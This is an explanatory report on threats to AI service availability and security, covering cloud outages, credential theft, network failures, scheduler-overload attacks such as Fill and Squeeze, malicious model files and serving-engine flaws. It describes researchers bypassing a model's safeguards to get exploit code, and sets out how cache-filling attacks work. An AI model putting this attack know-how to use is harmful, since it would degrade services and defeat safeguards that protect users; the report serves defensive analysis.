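An intruder with a valid credential can use the control plane without breaking out of a shared machine. Cloud customers prove who they are with passwords, secret access keys or temporary tokens, and the control plane can't easily distinguish a thief from the owner. Brackett's 2025 brief cites a test in which attackers used AWS keys within two minutes of their exposure on the code-sharing site GitHub. Depending on the rights attached to a key, a thief may be able only to read a log, or may be able to copy a model's weights or delete every machine that serves it.

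The theft of a provider's signing key is more dangerous. The provider uses this key to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so a thief can forge tokens for many customers without knowing their passwords.

In 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email in Exchange Online, the company's cloud email service. The group reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft never established how the group got the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June using detailed logs that Microsoft sold at the time as an extra. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that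 Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

The group was after email, and no AI service is known to have been affected. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a replacement caused a major cloud outage. This avoided the risk of another such outage but left a much larger risk to confidentiality.

### The outages of November 2026

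In November 2026 US officials described the opposite problem, in which companies broke their own systems by fixing security flaws too quickly. Exchange Online went down on November 12 for almost 24 hours. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide. JPMorgan Chase had a banking outage on November 16, and Apple's online services and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems on November 17.

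IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* lists login and connection problems in Amazon's Virginia region on November 15 and elevated errors at Claude on November 16. According to the article, nobody has established a common cause.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that the disruptions were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. A day earlier, he had said that companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, 2026). AI models had found thousands of flaws in the preceding months, which gave administrators more to fix and less time to test each fix. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, expects the work to take a couple of years (Townhall, *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason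 Behind Recent Tech Outages*, 2026).

The known details of these outages don't fit hurried patching well, though it is a plausible explanation in general. The FAA was replacing copper wire with fibre when a flood of data overwhelmed older equipment, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, but neither gave enough detail to show whether a security patch was involved. Clayton linked the NSA's problems to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The NSA spoke of scheduled maintenance and didn't mention PHP, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026).

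Microsoft has published the most detail about its outage. The defect came from a fix for gateway servers, which pass traffic to Exchange Online and other services. Microsoft rolled the fix out over several weeks from July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores.

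About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, Teams, switched to the same gateways as a routine precaution. Almost 14% of gateway capacity was already out of service. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak, and servers began to freeze. If a fraction f of the servers is down and the others share all the traffic equally, each remaining server carries

1 / (1 − f)

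times its usual load. With 14% down, that is 1.16 times the usual load, which Microsoft's servers could normally handle. With half of them down it is twice the usual load, and with 80% down it is five times. Each failure therefore made the next more likely. More than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them. When engineers restarted servers, waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them again.

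Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant, among the affected services. The outage also partly affected ChatGPT and Claude. Their models still worked, but the connectors that let them search a user's Microsoft email and calendar returned errors. A business that used Claude as a backup for Copilot would still have been unable to get an answer based on its email.

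No public evidence points to an attack on any of these systems. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, said in the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that pure coincidence was statistically improbable and suggested a shared vendor, update or dependency. Mark Giles of Ookla Research, whose parent company owns the outage tracker Downdetector, thinks coincidence is more likely, according to UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week*. Giles seems to have the better case, because the known causes differ so much. Large cloud outages are also fairly frequent. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* cites a company's count of 18 major outages at four providers between January and November 10, or about one every two and a half weeks.

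### Patching quickly or testing first

Operators have to choose between patching quickly and testing thoroughly, even if hurried patching didn't cause most of these outages. Brackett cites a Google Cloud finding that attackers now take five days on average to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, down from 32. A rollout that takes several weeks, like Microsoft's in July, would leave many servers exposed when attacks began.

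Suppose that d days of testing lower the chance that a patch causes an outage by Δp, and that on each of those days an attacker has a chance q of getting in through the unpatched flaw. If q is small, testing is worthwhile when

Δp × cost of an outage > q × d × cost of an intrusion

If testing a patch for a week before installing it lowers the chance of an outage by one percentage point, and the chance of an intrusion in the meantime is 0.1% a day, the operator should test first only if an intrusion would cost less than about 1.4 times as much as an outage. For an AI company, the theft of a model's weights would probably cost far more than that. If the flaw can only slow a service down, the company can test first.

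These probabilities are invented, and operators rarely know the real ones. Microsoft's experience also shows that waiting longer may not expose a defect, because this one appeared only under a combination of conditions that the tests hadn't reproduced. Testing on the newest machines under peak load might have done more to expose it than another month of ordinary use.

An operator can also limit the damage from a bad patch by patching a small group of servers first, keeping that group separate from the rest, and making sure it can quickly restore the old version. After the November outage, Microsoft planned smaller failure zones and stronger divisions between its gateway servers, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled*. A company that serves models can do the same with groups of accelerators, but it needs enough spare accelerators to keep serving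 users while each group is offline.

### Flaws that never enter the public record

Customers can weigh fixing a flaw quickly against testing the fix first only if they know about the flaw. The provider fixes flaws in the cloud's own software, often without telling anyone. Public databases give each known flaw, such as the one in the Nvidia toolkit, a CVE number, but cloud providers do not consistently request one when customers have nothing to install. Brackett's 2026 brief reports that Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws of this kind. The promises do not cover less serious flaws, and the companies decide which flaws are critical.

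A flaw without a CVE number can't enter CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. In March 2026 the catalogue had 1,551 entries, and the main US database of flaws had 339,010. Neither figure shows how many cloud flaws are missing. An AI company comparing two clouds by their public records could prefer the worse one, because a provider that discloses less appears to have fewer problems.

No organization systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in the others, even though separately built clouds often use the same open-source components or similar designs. A researcher who finds a weakness in one provider's system for isolating customers has to contact the other providers individually or hope they read about it.

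Providers are more open about outages. AWS has committed to publishing a summary after any failure with broad and significant effects, and keeping it available for at least five years. Customers notice an outage anyway, so the provider gains little from silence, but they may never notice that someone could have read their data. Details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, which is a good reason to delay publication until the fix is in place, but not to withhold the details permanently.

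### When a provider or government withdraws a model

A provider can use the same systems that admit paying customers to shut them out, so customers can lose service without any fault or intrusion. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A government can also order a company to cut off far more people, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

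On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, including Americans.

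The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that older models, including some of its competitors', could do the same, and argued that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people. The company had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and its statements give only one side of the dispute, so they are better evidence for the dates and how the suspension worked than for whether the order was justified.

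On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, almost 19 days after the order. No chip, building or network had failed, but an outage of that length alone would reduce a service's availability over a year to about 95%.

Customers who had arranged to use Fable 5 through two clouds lost it in both at once. They could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't affect. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft also took longer to return, and Anthropic promised only to restore it as quickly as possible.

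The restored service included a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

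## Networks and traffic overload

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on purpose. Users can also lose access to a model that is running normally, because their requests don't reach it or other requests have used up its capacity. The connection may fail at a cable, a router, the domain name system (DNS) or a content delivery network, and the user sees much the same error each time.

### Undersea cables

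Nearly all internet traffic between continents travels through cables on the seabed. When one breaks, routers send its traffic over others, which may be longer and may become congested.

On September 6, 2025, two cable systems failed near Jeddah, on the Saudi coast of the Red Sea. The damage slowed internet access across the Middle East and South Asia, according to Shafaq News' *Iran’s undersea cable threat raises risks for Iraq*. Microsoft warned customers of longer delays on Azure traffic through the Middle East and rerouted it. By that evening the company no longer detected a problem, although repairs to undersea cables usually take weeks. No AI service is known to have gone down. The cable industry's protection committee thought a commercial ship had probably caused the damage. *What might happen if Iran makes good on threats* (Khatiri, 2026) blames the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen,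 but offers no evidence.

A broken cable should disrupt a chatbot less than a video service, because text needs little network capacity. If a long answer takes up 300 kilobytes, most of it overhead sent with each token, a link of one gigabit per second can carry about 400 such answers every second. Users in a congested region would still notice slow or stalled answers, because text waits in the same queues as other traffic.

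Iran has threatened to cut undersea cables. Its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, issued a warning in October 2026, and on October 21 Yadollah Javani of the Revolutionary Guards said Iran could hit seven major cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz. Two unnamed Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans for such attacks if the United States and Israel struck again. One of them said Iran would also try to prevent repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*. Neither explained how or where Iran would attack.

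Estimates of the disruption that cable damage could cause differ widely. Shafaq News reports that the editor of the hardline Iranian newspaper Kayhan claimed even limited damage could disrupt more than 80% of commercial, banking and military communications. Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, told Reuters that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Mauldin's figure is the better guide to the worldwide effect, but it doesn't show how badly the Gulf would be affected. UKNIP's *Iran Threatens Undersea Internet Cables in Strait of Hormuz* predicts the worst disruption in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and Iraq. People there could have trouble reaching models abroad, and any data center there could have trouble serving users elsewhere. The UAE is less exposed because it also has a coast outside the strait, where many cables land.

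A wartime repair could take much longer than the one off Jeddah, because repair ships need insurance and permits to enter territorial waters. Analysts saw ships linked to Iran near cable routes in early November, but UKNIP reports no confirmed evidence that they tried to damage anything. The Red Sea would be a more valuable target than the strait, but according to Tiền Phong's *Iran dọa nhắm mục tiêu vào tuyến cáp ngầm dưới biển*, Iran has not publicly threatened the cables there.

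A company with a backup data center should check which cables lead to it. Tae Oh, the founder of Spacecoin, says in TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* that several cloud regions may rely on the same land networks and gateways. He has an interest in the argument because he promotes satellite internet as the remedy, but an operator can check the claim against a map of its own connections.

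### Routing and name lookup

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and routers use these announcements to choose a path for traffic. If a network withdraws an announcement by mistake, traffic can't reach those addresses, even if every cable and server works.

A routing failure of this kind disrupted ChatGPT on July 23, 2026. OpenAI (2026) traces it to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system isolated more network devices than intended and removed the routes into and out of one region. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depend on then failed or timed out. OpenAI's engineers moved traffic to other regions, and the provider restored the connection after about three hours and forty minutes.

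The provider's automatic protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many machines, then began to drop traffic in several more regions. OpenAI had to ask the provider to lift the protection, and OpenAI's services did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m. Pacific time, almost seven hours after the trouble began.

OpenAI doesn't name the provider, but it was very likely Microsoft. Network World's *Microsoft’s Californian outage* describes an outage in Microsoft's West US region that began at the same time, 7:44 a.m., for the same reason. Microsoft had checked beforehand that one of two redundant paths would stay in service. Its automation then isolated devices that the check had not covered. Services that ran entirely inside the region kept working, but that doesn't help a chatbot whose users are all outside it.

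An attacker can also redirect traffic by announcing addresses that belong to someone else, because networks accept many announcements on trust. In April 2018, attackers did this to Amazon's name-lookup service for about two hours and sent some users of a cryptocurrency wallet to a fake site. Users who ignored their browser's warning lost about $150,000. The same method could send chatbot users to a copy that records what they type. Encryption certificates protect users who heed browser warnings, and operators can register their addresses cryptographically so that other networks reject some false announcements.

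The Amazon outage of October 2025 began with an empty name record, but attackers can also make name lookups fail by overwhelming the servers that answer them. On October 21, 2016, attackers used hacked cameras and home routers to flood the DNS company Dyn, and many people couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit for much of the day. Devices and internet providers store recent lookups for minutes or hours, so users lose access gradually as those copies expire. An AI company can guard against this by hiring two DNS firms and keeping their records identical.

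### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare cut many users off from ChatGPT, Claude and a large number of ordinary websites. The models were still running, but OpenAI and Anthropic received users' traffic through Cloudflare's network, which was returning errors.

Cloudflare attributes the fault to a change in database permissions. The database began to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognize bots. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its machines around the world every few minutes. The software had a fixed limit on the number of entries in the file and crashed when the file exceeded it.

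The errors began at about 11:20 UTC. At first the network recovered and failed again every few minutes, because engineers had changed only part of the database and some versions of the file were still good. This pattern led Cloudflare to suspect a large DDoS attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems worked normally by 17:06.

Cloudflare's machines are spread across hundreds of cities, which protects well against a fire or a cut cable but didn't help here because they all received the same file. Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to route around the problem because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. An AI company that wants a second route for traffic to reach its service therefore needs to set it up in advance, with a login and DNS records that don't depend on the first.

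### What happened on September 3, 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), failed at about the same time as Claude and ChatGPT. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that such outages are common but that it was unusual for all three services to go down at once. The tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its most for that service in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

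The companies' own statements don't match early press speculation that one shared fault caused the outages. The Greek news site Tothemaonline, for example, suggested a problem with a large cloud, international routing or DNS. The times below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

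| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | Outage at its Memphis compute center |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55, after a second period of errors | Routing error, fixed at about 15:17 |

Gemini doesn't belong in this table. Users complained about it, but CircleID found no Gemini incident on that date in Google's public service history. International Business Times mentions only a partial fault affecting newly created access keys in Google AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

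No common cause has been established for the failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September. Cloudflare denied having any significant outage, according to Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември*. Public status pages showed no major incident at Amazon or Microsoft. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* concluded that the evidence supported "overlapping outages, not one common outage".

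The same fault may have affected Grok and Claude, which failed within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic is one of its compute partners. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that in May Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 GPUs, mainly to serve Claude. If so, Grok presumably runs in another building, and a shared fault would have had to affect something that both buildings use, such as power or network connections. Engadget reports that Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related.

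Dir.bg points out that a fault in Memphis would not explain ChatGPT's failure, which began 80 minutes after Claude's. That may have been chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' own figures that ChatGPT was down for about 8 hours in 90 days and Claude for about 13. Suppose these were separate outages of one hour each, at random times. Two outages overlap if they start less than an hour apart, so the expected number of overlaps in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, is

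8 × 13 × 2 / 2,160 ≈ 0.1

or about one every two and a half years. If all the outages fall within ten busy hours on weekdays, when engineers make changes and traffic peaks, there are only about 640 hours to share and the expected number rises to 0.3, which is more than one a year. A third independent failure at the same time would be much rarer. But if one fault in Memphis hit both Grok and Claude, only ChatGPT's timing needs a coincidence, and a fairly ordinary one.

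The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also had problems that day and blamed them on the failures of Grok and Claude. Whether the failures were related made no difference to a customer who had kept one of these models as a backup for another.

### Floods of traffic

A service can also become unreachable when it receives too many requests, which can happen by accident. OpenAI (2026) reports that on July 14, 2026, a change to its routing sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it, so some users couldn't load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes.

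Attackers also overload services on purpose. Some floods fill the network connection with meaningless data, which a content delivery network can usually absorb. Others send requests that look normal, so the servers have to do some work before they can reject them.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface had repeated outages on November 8 and 9, 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first blamed heavy demand for features announced two days before the outages began. OpenAI then reported an abnormal traffic pattern that resembled a DDoS attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and cited OpenAI's links with Israel. OpenAI never publicly confirmed who was behind the traffic, so the attribution rests on the group's claim. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group and accused it of tens of thousands of attacks.

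The group had attacked Microsoft earlier in 2023. Microsoft described floods of web requests, some designed to bypass the copies stored in a content delivery network and reach the servers behind it. Nearly every chatbot prompt has to reach the servers behind such a network anyway. Requiring users to log in helps because the service can discard anonymous requests before they reach an accelerator, but the login system then has to withstand the flood.

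Delays grow long before a service is completely full. In the simplest model, one machine handles requests one at a time, and they arrive at random. The average time from arrival to answer is

T = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the time that the work itself takes and ρ is the fraction of time that the machine is busy. If the work takes 2 seconds, a user waits 4 seconds in total when the machine is busy half the time, 20 seconds at 90% and 200 seconds at 99%. A large service has many machines and can run closer to full before its users notice, but then its delays rise just as steeply. An attacker only has to use up the capacity that ordinary users have left over.

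Operators defend their services by limiting requests per customer and filtering suspicious traffic. A filter can also mistake real users for an attack, as OpenAI's July 23 outage showed. Recovery is delicate because users and their software keep retrying failed requests. After its November 2026 outage, Microsoft restored services gradually and checked their stability at each stage, according to DNA India's *Microsoft reveals reasons behind global outage, hitting airline operations in India*.

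### How users share a GPU's memory

An attacker may not need a flood of requests to overload a server, because one request to a language model can use thousands of times as much computing as another. Whether a request that uses a lot of computing slows down other users depends on how the server divides its GPU among them.

Older systems put requests into a fixed batch and waited for the longest answer to finish before starting the next batch, so one user who asked for a very long answer delayed everyone else. Modern systems use continuous batching, in which the scheduler can change the batch each time the model produces a token. When one answer finishes, another request takes its place, so a long answer occupies only its own slot.

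All the requests in a batch still share the GPU's memory, including the cache of intermediate results, known as the key-value (KV) cache. A conversation of L tokens takes up

M = 2 × L × n × h × d × b

bytes, where n is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads (parallel units that read the cache) in each layer, d the size of each head and b the number of bytes per value. The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value.

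Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and uses 2 bytes per value. Its key-value cache therefore takes about 147 kilobytes per token, or 1.5 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. If the serving software reserves 90% of a 48-gigabyte GPU's memory for the weights and the cache, the weights leave about 27 gigabytes for the cache, enough for 18 such conversations.

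When the cache is full, the scheduler either makes new requests wait or interrupts a running one. An interrupted request loses its place in the cache, so the server later has to recompute its results or copy them back from the computer's main memory.

### Attacks on the scheduler

Earlier research on slowing down language models focused on making their answers longer. A model ends its answer by producing a special end token, so an attacker can lengthen the answer with a prompt that makes this token unlikely. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether these longer answers harm anyone other than the attacker.

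The first experiment ran Qwen3-8B on one Nvidia L40S GPU with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and sent it prompts from LoopLLM, a strong earlier attack. Even when these prompts made up 50% to 75% of all requests, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers. Each later token took about 7% longer, because the GPU had more cached data to read at every step.

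Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on this harm. As long as memory isn't short, one malicious request adds on average at most

(time to process the malicious prompt) / B

to another user's wait for a first token, where B is the number of slots in the batch. The length of the malicious answer doesn't appear in the formula. If the prompt takes 0.4 seconds to process and there are 16 slots, the added wait is at most 25 milliseconds.

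The limit no longer holds when memory runs out, which the paper's own attack, Fill and Squeeze, is designed to cause. In the "fill" stage, requests with long answers take up most of the cache. vLLM normally admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in line needs more memory than is free, all the requests behind it wait, including short ones that would fit.

In the "squeeze" stage, small additional requests keep pushing the cache over its limit, so the scheduler repeatedly interrupts and restores conversations. If 100 extra tokens force the server to recompute an 8,000-token conversation, the operator processes 80 tokens for each one the attacker paid for. The attacker can't see the cache but can estimate how full it is from how fast tokens arrive.

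Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on three small open-weight models, using one GPU per test. The table gives normal users' average wait for the first token and, in brackets, what the attacker's tokens would have cost per run at typical prices. ExtendAttack is an earlier method that uses prompts to provoke very long reasoning. Fill and Squeeze can use either such prompts or plain text.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack alone | Fill and Squeeze, plain text | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
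|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s ($0.92) | 11.05 s ($0.75) | 35.95 s ($0.42) |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s ($0.68) | 97.83 s ($0.67) | 104.50 s ($0.46) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s ($0.85) | 5.31 s ($0.95) | 16.08 s ($0.86) |

With plain text, the wait grew by a factor of about 75 on Qwen and 742 on Gemma. The average wait on Qwen was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited around 400 seconds or more, by which time most people would have given up.

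The timing of requests mattered much more than their number. Engorgio, an older attack, sent 4,613 requests to Qwen at a cost of $1.18 and did not increase the wait. Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack needed only 73 requests to cause a wait of 36 seconds. A defender who monitors only the number of requests could easily miss the Fill and Squeeze attack.

However, the paper's claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective is too strong. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone increased the wait more than 160-fold, and it outperformed the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze at lower cost. Adding Fill and Squeeze to it raised the wait only from 13.29 to 16.08 seconds, at almost the same cost. If a model is prone to very long answers, they can evidently fill the cache without clever timing.

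### From one GPU to a commercial service

Wang and colleagues used the default settings of vLLM, with no filter on prompts and no limit on how much of the cache one customer could fill. They also trained their method of estimating memory use on a copy of the system they attacked. A commercial provider keeps its setup secret and spreads requests over many machines, so an attacker can't easily direct enough requests to the same GPU.

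When a model was spread over four GPUs instead of two, the same attack caused much shorter waits, and with eight GPUs it no longer worked. An attacker could send more requests, and the tokens might still be cheap, but the attacker would need many accounts that the provider didn't recognize as linked.

In Wang and colleagues' simulations of busy periods, based on records of real traffic, the attack cost about 40% less because ordinary users had already filled much of the cache. A provider that runs its accelerators nearly full to save money is therefore easier to attack, and most providers are short of accelerators during busy periods.

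Several changes to the software would help, and each has a cost:

- A limit on the share of the cache that one customer may use stops that customer from filling it. The limit has to apply to the person or company behind the accounts, since an attacker can spread requests over many accounts.
- A strict maximum answer length keeps any one request from growing too large, but it also cuts off users with a real need for long answers.
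- If the scheduler lets small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit, short questions no longer get stuck. Users with long documents may then wait a very long time.
- Sending tokens in groups instead of one by one hides the timing that reveals how full the cache is. The attacker can continue without it, but less efficiently.

Filters that look for unnatural text catch some of the older attacks, whose prompts can look like gibberish, but miss the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze because its prompts read like ordinary requests for long answers. Fairer scheduling is also an incomplete defense, because requests that are already running still hold memory. Other users' answers may therefore start promptly and then arrive slowly.

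## Model files and serving software

An attacker who tampers with a model's file, or with the programs that load and run it, may be able to read every prompt or change the answers without users noticing. By contrast, filling a GPU's cache slows the model down but leaves it intact. Many serving programs are open source, and operators download them from the same few public sites.

### From stored weights to a running endpoint

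An operator serving an open-weight model usually downloads the weights, in one of several file formats, from a repository such as Hugging Face. The operator then starts a container from a stored template called a container image. Inside the container, a serving engine such as vLLM or Nvidia's Triton loads the weights into the accelerators and answers requests. Many companies put a gateway in front of the engine to give their applications a single address, or endpoint, for models from several suppliers. An update system can later replace any of these parts across all the machines.

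A company that serves its own closed model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, keeps the weights in private storage instead of a public repository. The other steps are much the same.

| Step | What the operator trusts | What tampering could change | Would the operator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | The publisher's account and the site that stores the files | The weights, or scripts stored beside them | Probably not, if the model still does well in ordinary tests |
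| File format | That loading the file only reads numbers | Anything the loading program has permission to change | Rarely, because the model may work normally afterwards |
| Container image | Whoever built it, and the authors of every package inside | The engine, its libraries and its settings | Only by comparing the image with a known good copy |
| Serving engine | Its developers and the libraries they chose | Prompts, answers, and weights in memory | A crash, yes; quiet copying, only from network logs |
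| Gateway | Its developers, who indirectly handle the keys to every supplier | Where requests go and who can read them | Perhaps from an unexpected bill, if a thief uses the keys |
| Update system | Whoever can approve a release | Any of the other parts, on every machine | Quickly if the service breaks, otherwise perhaps never |

Testing a model's answers is a poor way to find altered weights. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the open-weight model GPT-J so that it named the wrong first man on the moon. The altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on the benchmark the company used. To notice the change, an operator would have had to ask who first walked on the moon or compare the file with the original.

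### Why loading a model can run code

For years, PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include calling a function chosen by whoever wrote the file. A malicious file can therefore run code before the model receives its first prompt, with all the permissions of the program that loads it. The attacker doesn't need to change the weights, so the model may still work normally.

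Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which has no instruction for calling a function. The file starts with a short header that lists each array of weights with its name, number type, shape and position. The rest is plain numbers. A program can check the header against the file's size, since an array of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at 2 bytes each must take up 33,554,432 bytes. Safetensors keeps code out of the weights file, but it can't show whether someone has changed the numbers.

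Code can also arrive in files that accompany the weights. In May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer reported a Hugging Face repository that imitated a small OpenAI tool. Its loading script installed a program that stole data from Windows computers. Loading programs can also treat harmless-looking data as code. Many model files include a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. In 2024, a researcher showed that one popular program would execute commands hidden in the template of a GGUF file, although the GGUF format stores only data.

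Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked weights files from running arbitrary functions. An earlier version of this restricted mode had a flaw that still let code run. PickleBall, a 2025 paper on a tool for loading pickle files more safely, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous instructions, but the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models in 2025 that the scanner had missed. The files were deliberately broken, which made the scan fail, but Python still executed the instructions before the broken part.

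### A flaw copied from engine to engine

A large model may run on several servers, whose engine processes exchange messages over a network. Some engines used pickle for these messages too. No password was required, so anyone who could reach the connection could send a message that ran code on a server full of accelerators.

The security company Oligo Security found this first in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then found nearly identical code in other engines. Developers had copied files from one project to another, in some cases line for line. In SGLang, an engine that competes with vLLM, the vulnerable file even begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo published the whole series in November 2025, by which time the projects had responded very differently:

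| Project | Flaw disclosed | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with a plain data format |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with a plain data format |
| SGLang | No separate date given | Incomplete fixes |
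| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No separate date given | None |

The flaw is serious only if an attacker can reach the connection, which operators should keep on a private network. This may be why ratings of its severity differ widely. The Hacker News (2025) gives two for the flaw in Llama Stack, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo found thousands of connections of this type open to the public internet and says some clearly belonged to AI servers in commercial use, but doesn't say how many. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Still, SGLang's incomplete fixes seem to have mattered, because further flaws of the same kind were reported in SGLang in March 2026 by the CERT Coordination Center, a US organization that publishes reports of software flaws.

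Engines have had other serious flaws. In August 2025 Wiz described several flaws in Triton that together let an outsider take over a server without logging in. The first was an error message that revealed the name of an internal area of memory. Nvidia fixed the flaws in version 25.07. In November 2025 vLLM's developers fixed a flaw in how the engine loaded prompts that users had already converted into numbers. A malicious prompt of this kind could crash the server and possibly run code on it.

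The vLLM flaw that the developers disclosed in February 2026 came partly from a memory error in an outside library. vLLM uses such libraries to decode videos so that it can answer questions about them, and a specially made video could trigger the error. An operator who served only text did not need the decoder but may have installed it anyway.

No commercial chatbot is known to have been broken into through these engine flaws, but criminals look for exposed AI servers. In a campaign that Oligo calls ShadowRay, they took over clusters through Ray, a program that distributes AI work across many machines, and used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

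### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets one application use models from many suppliers. It may hold a customer's keys for all of them, so a company that keeps a second model in reserve can lose access to both in one theft. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from the maker of a competing gateway, reports that LiteLLM's Python package is downloaded over 95 million times a month. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of the package that stole passwords and keys.

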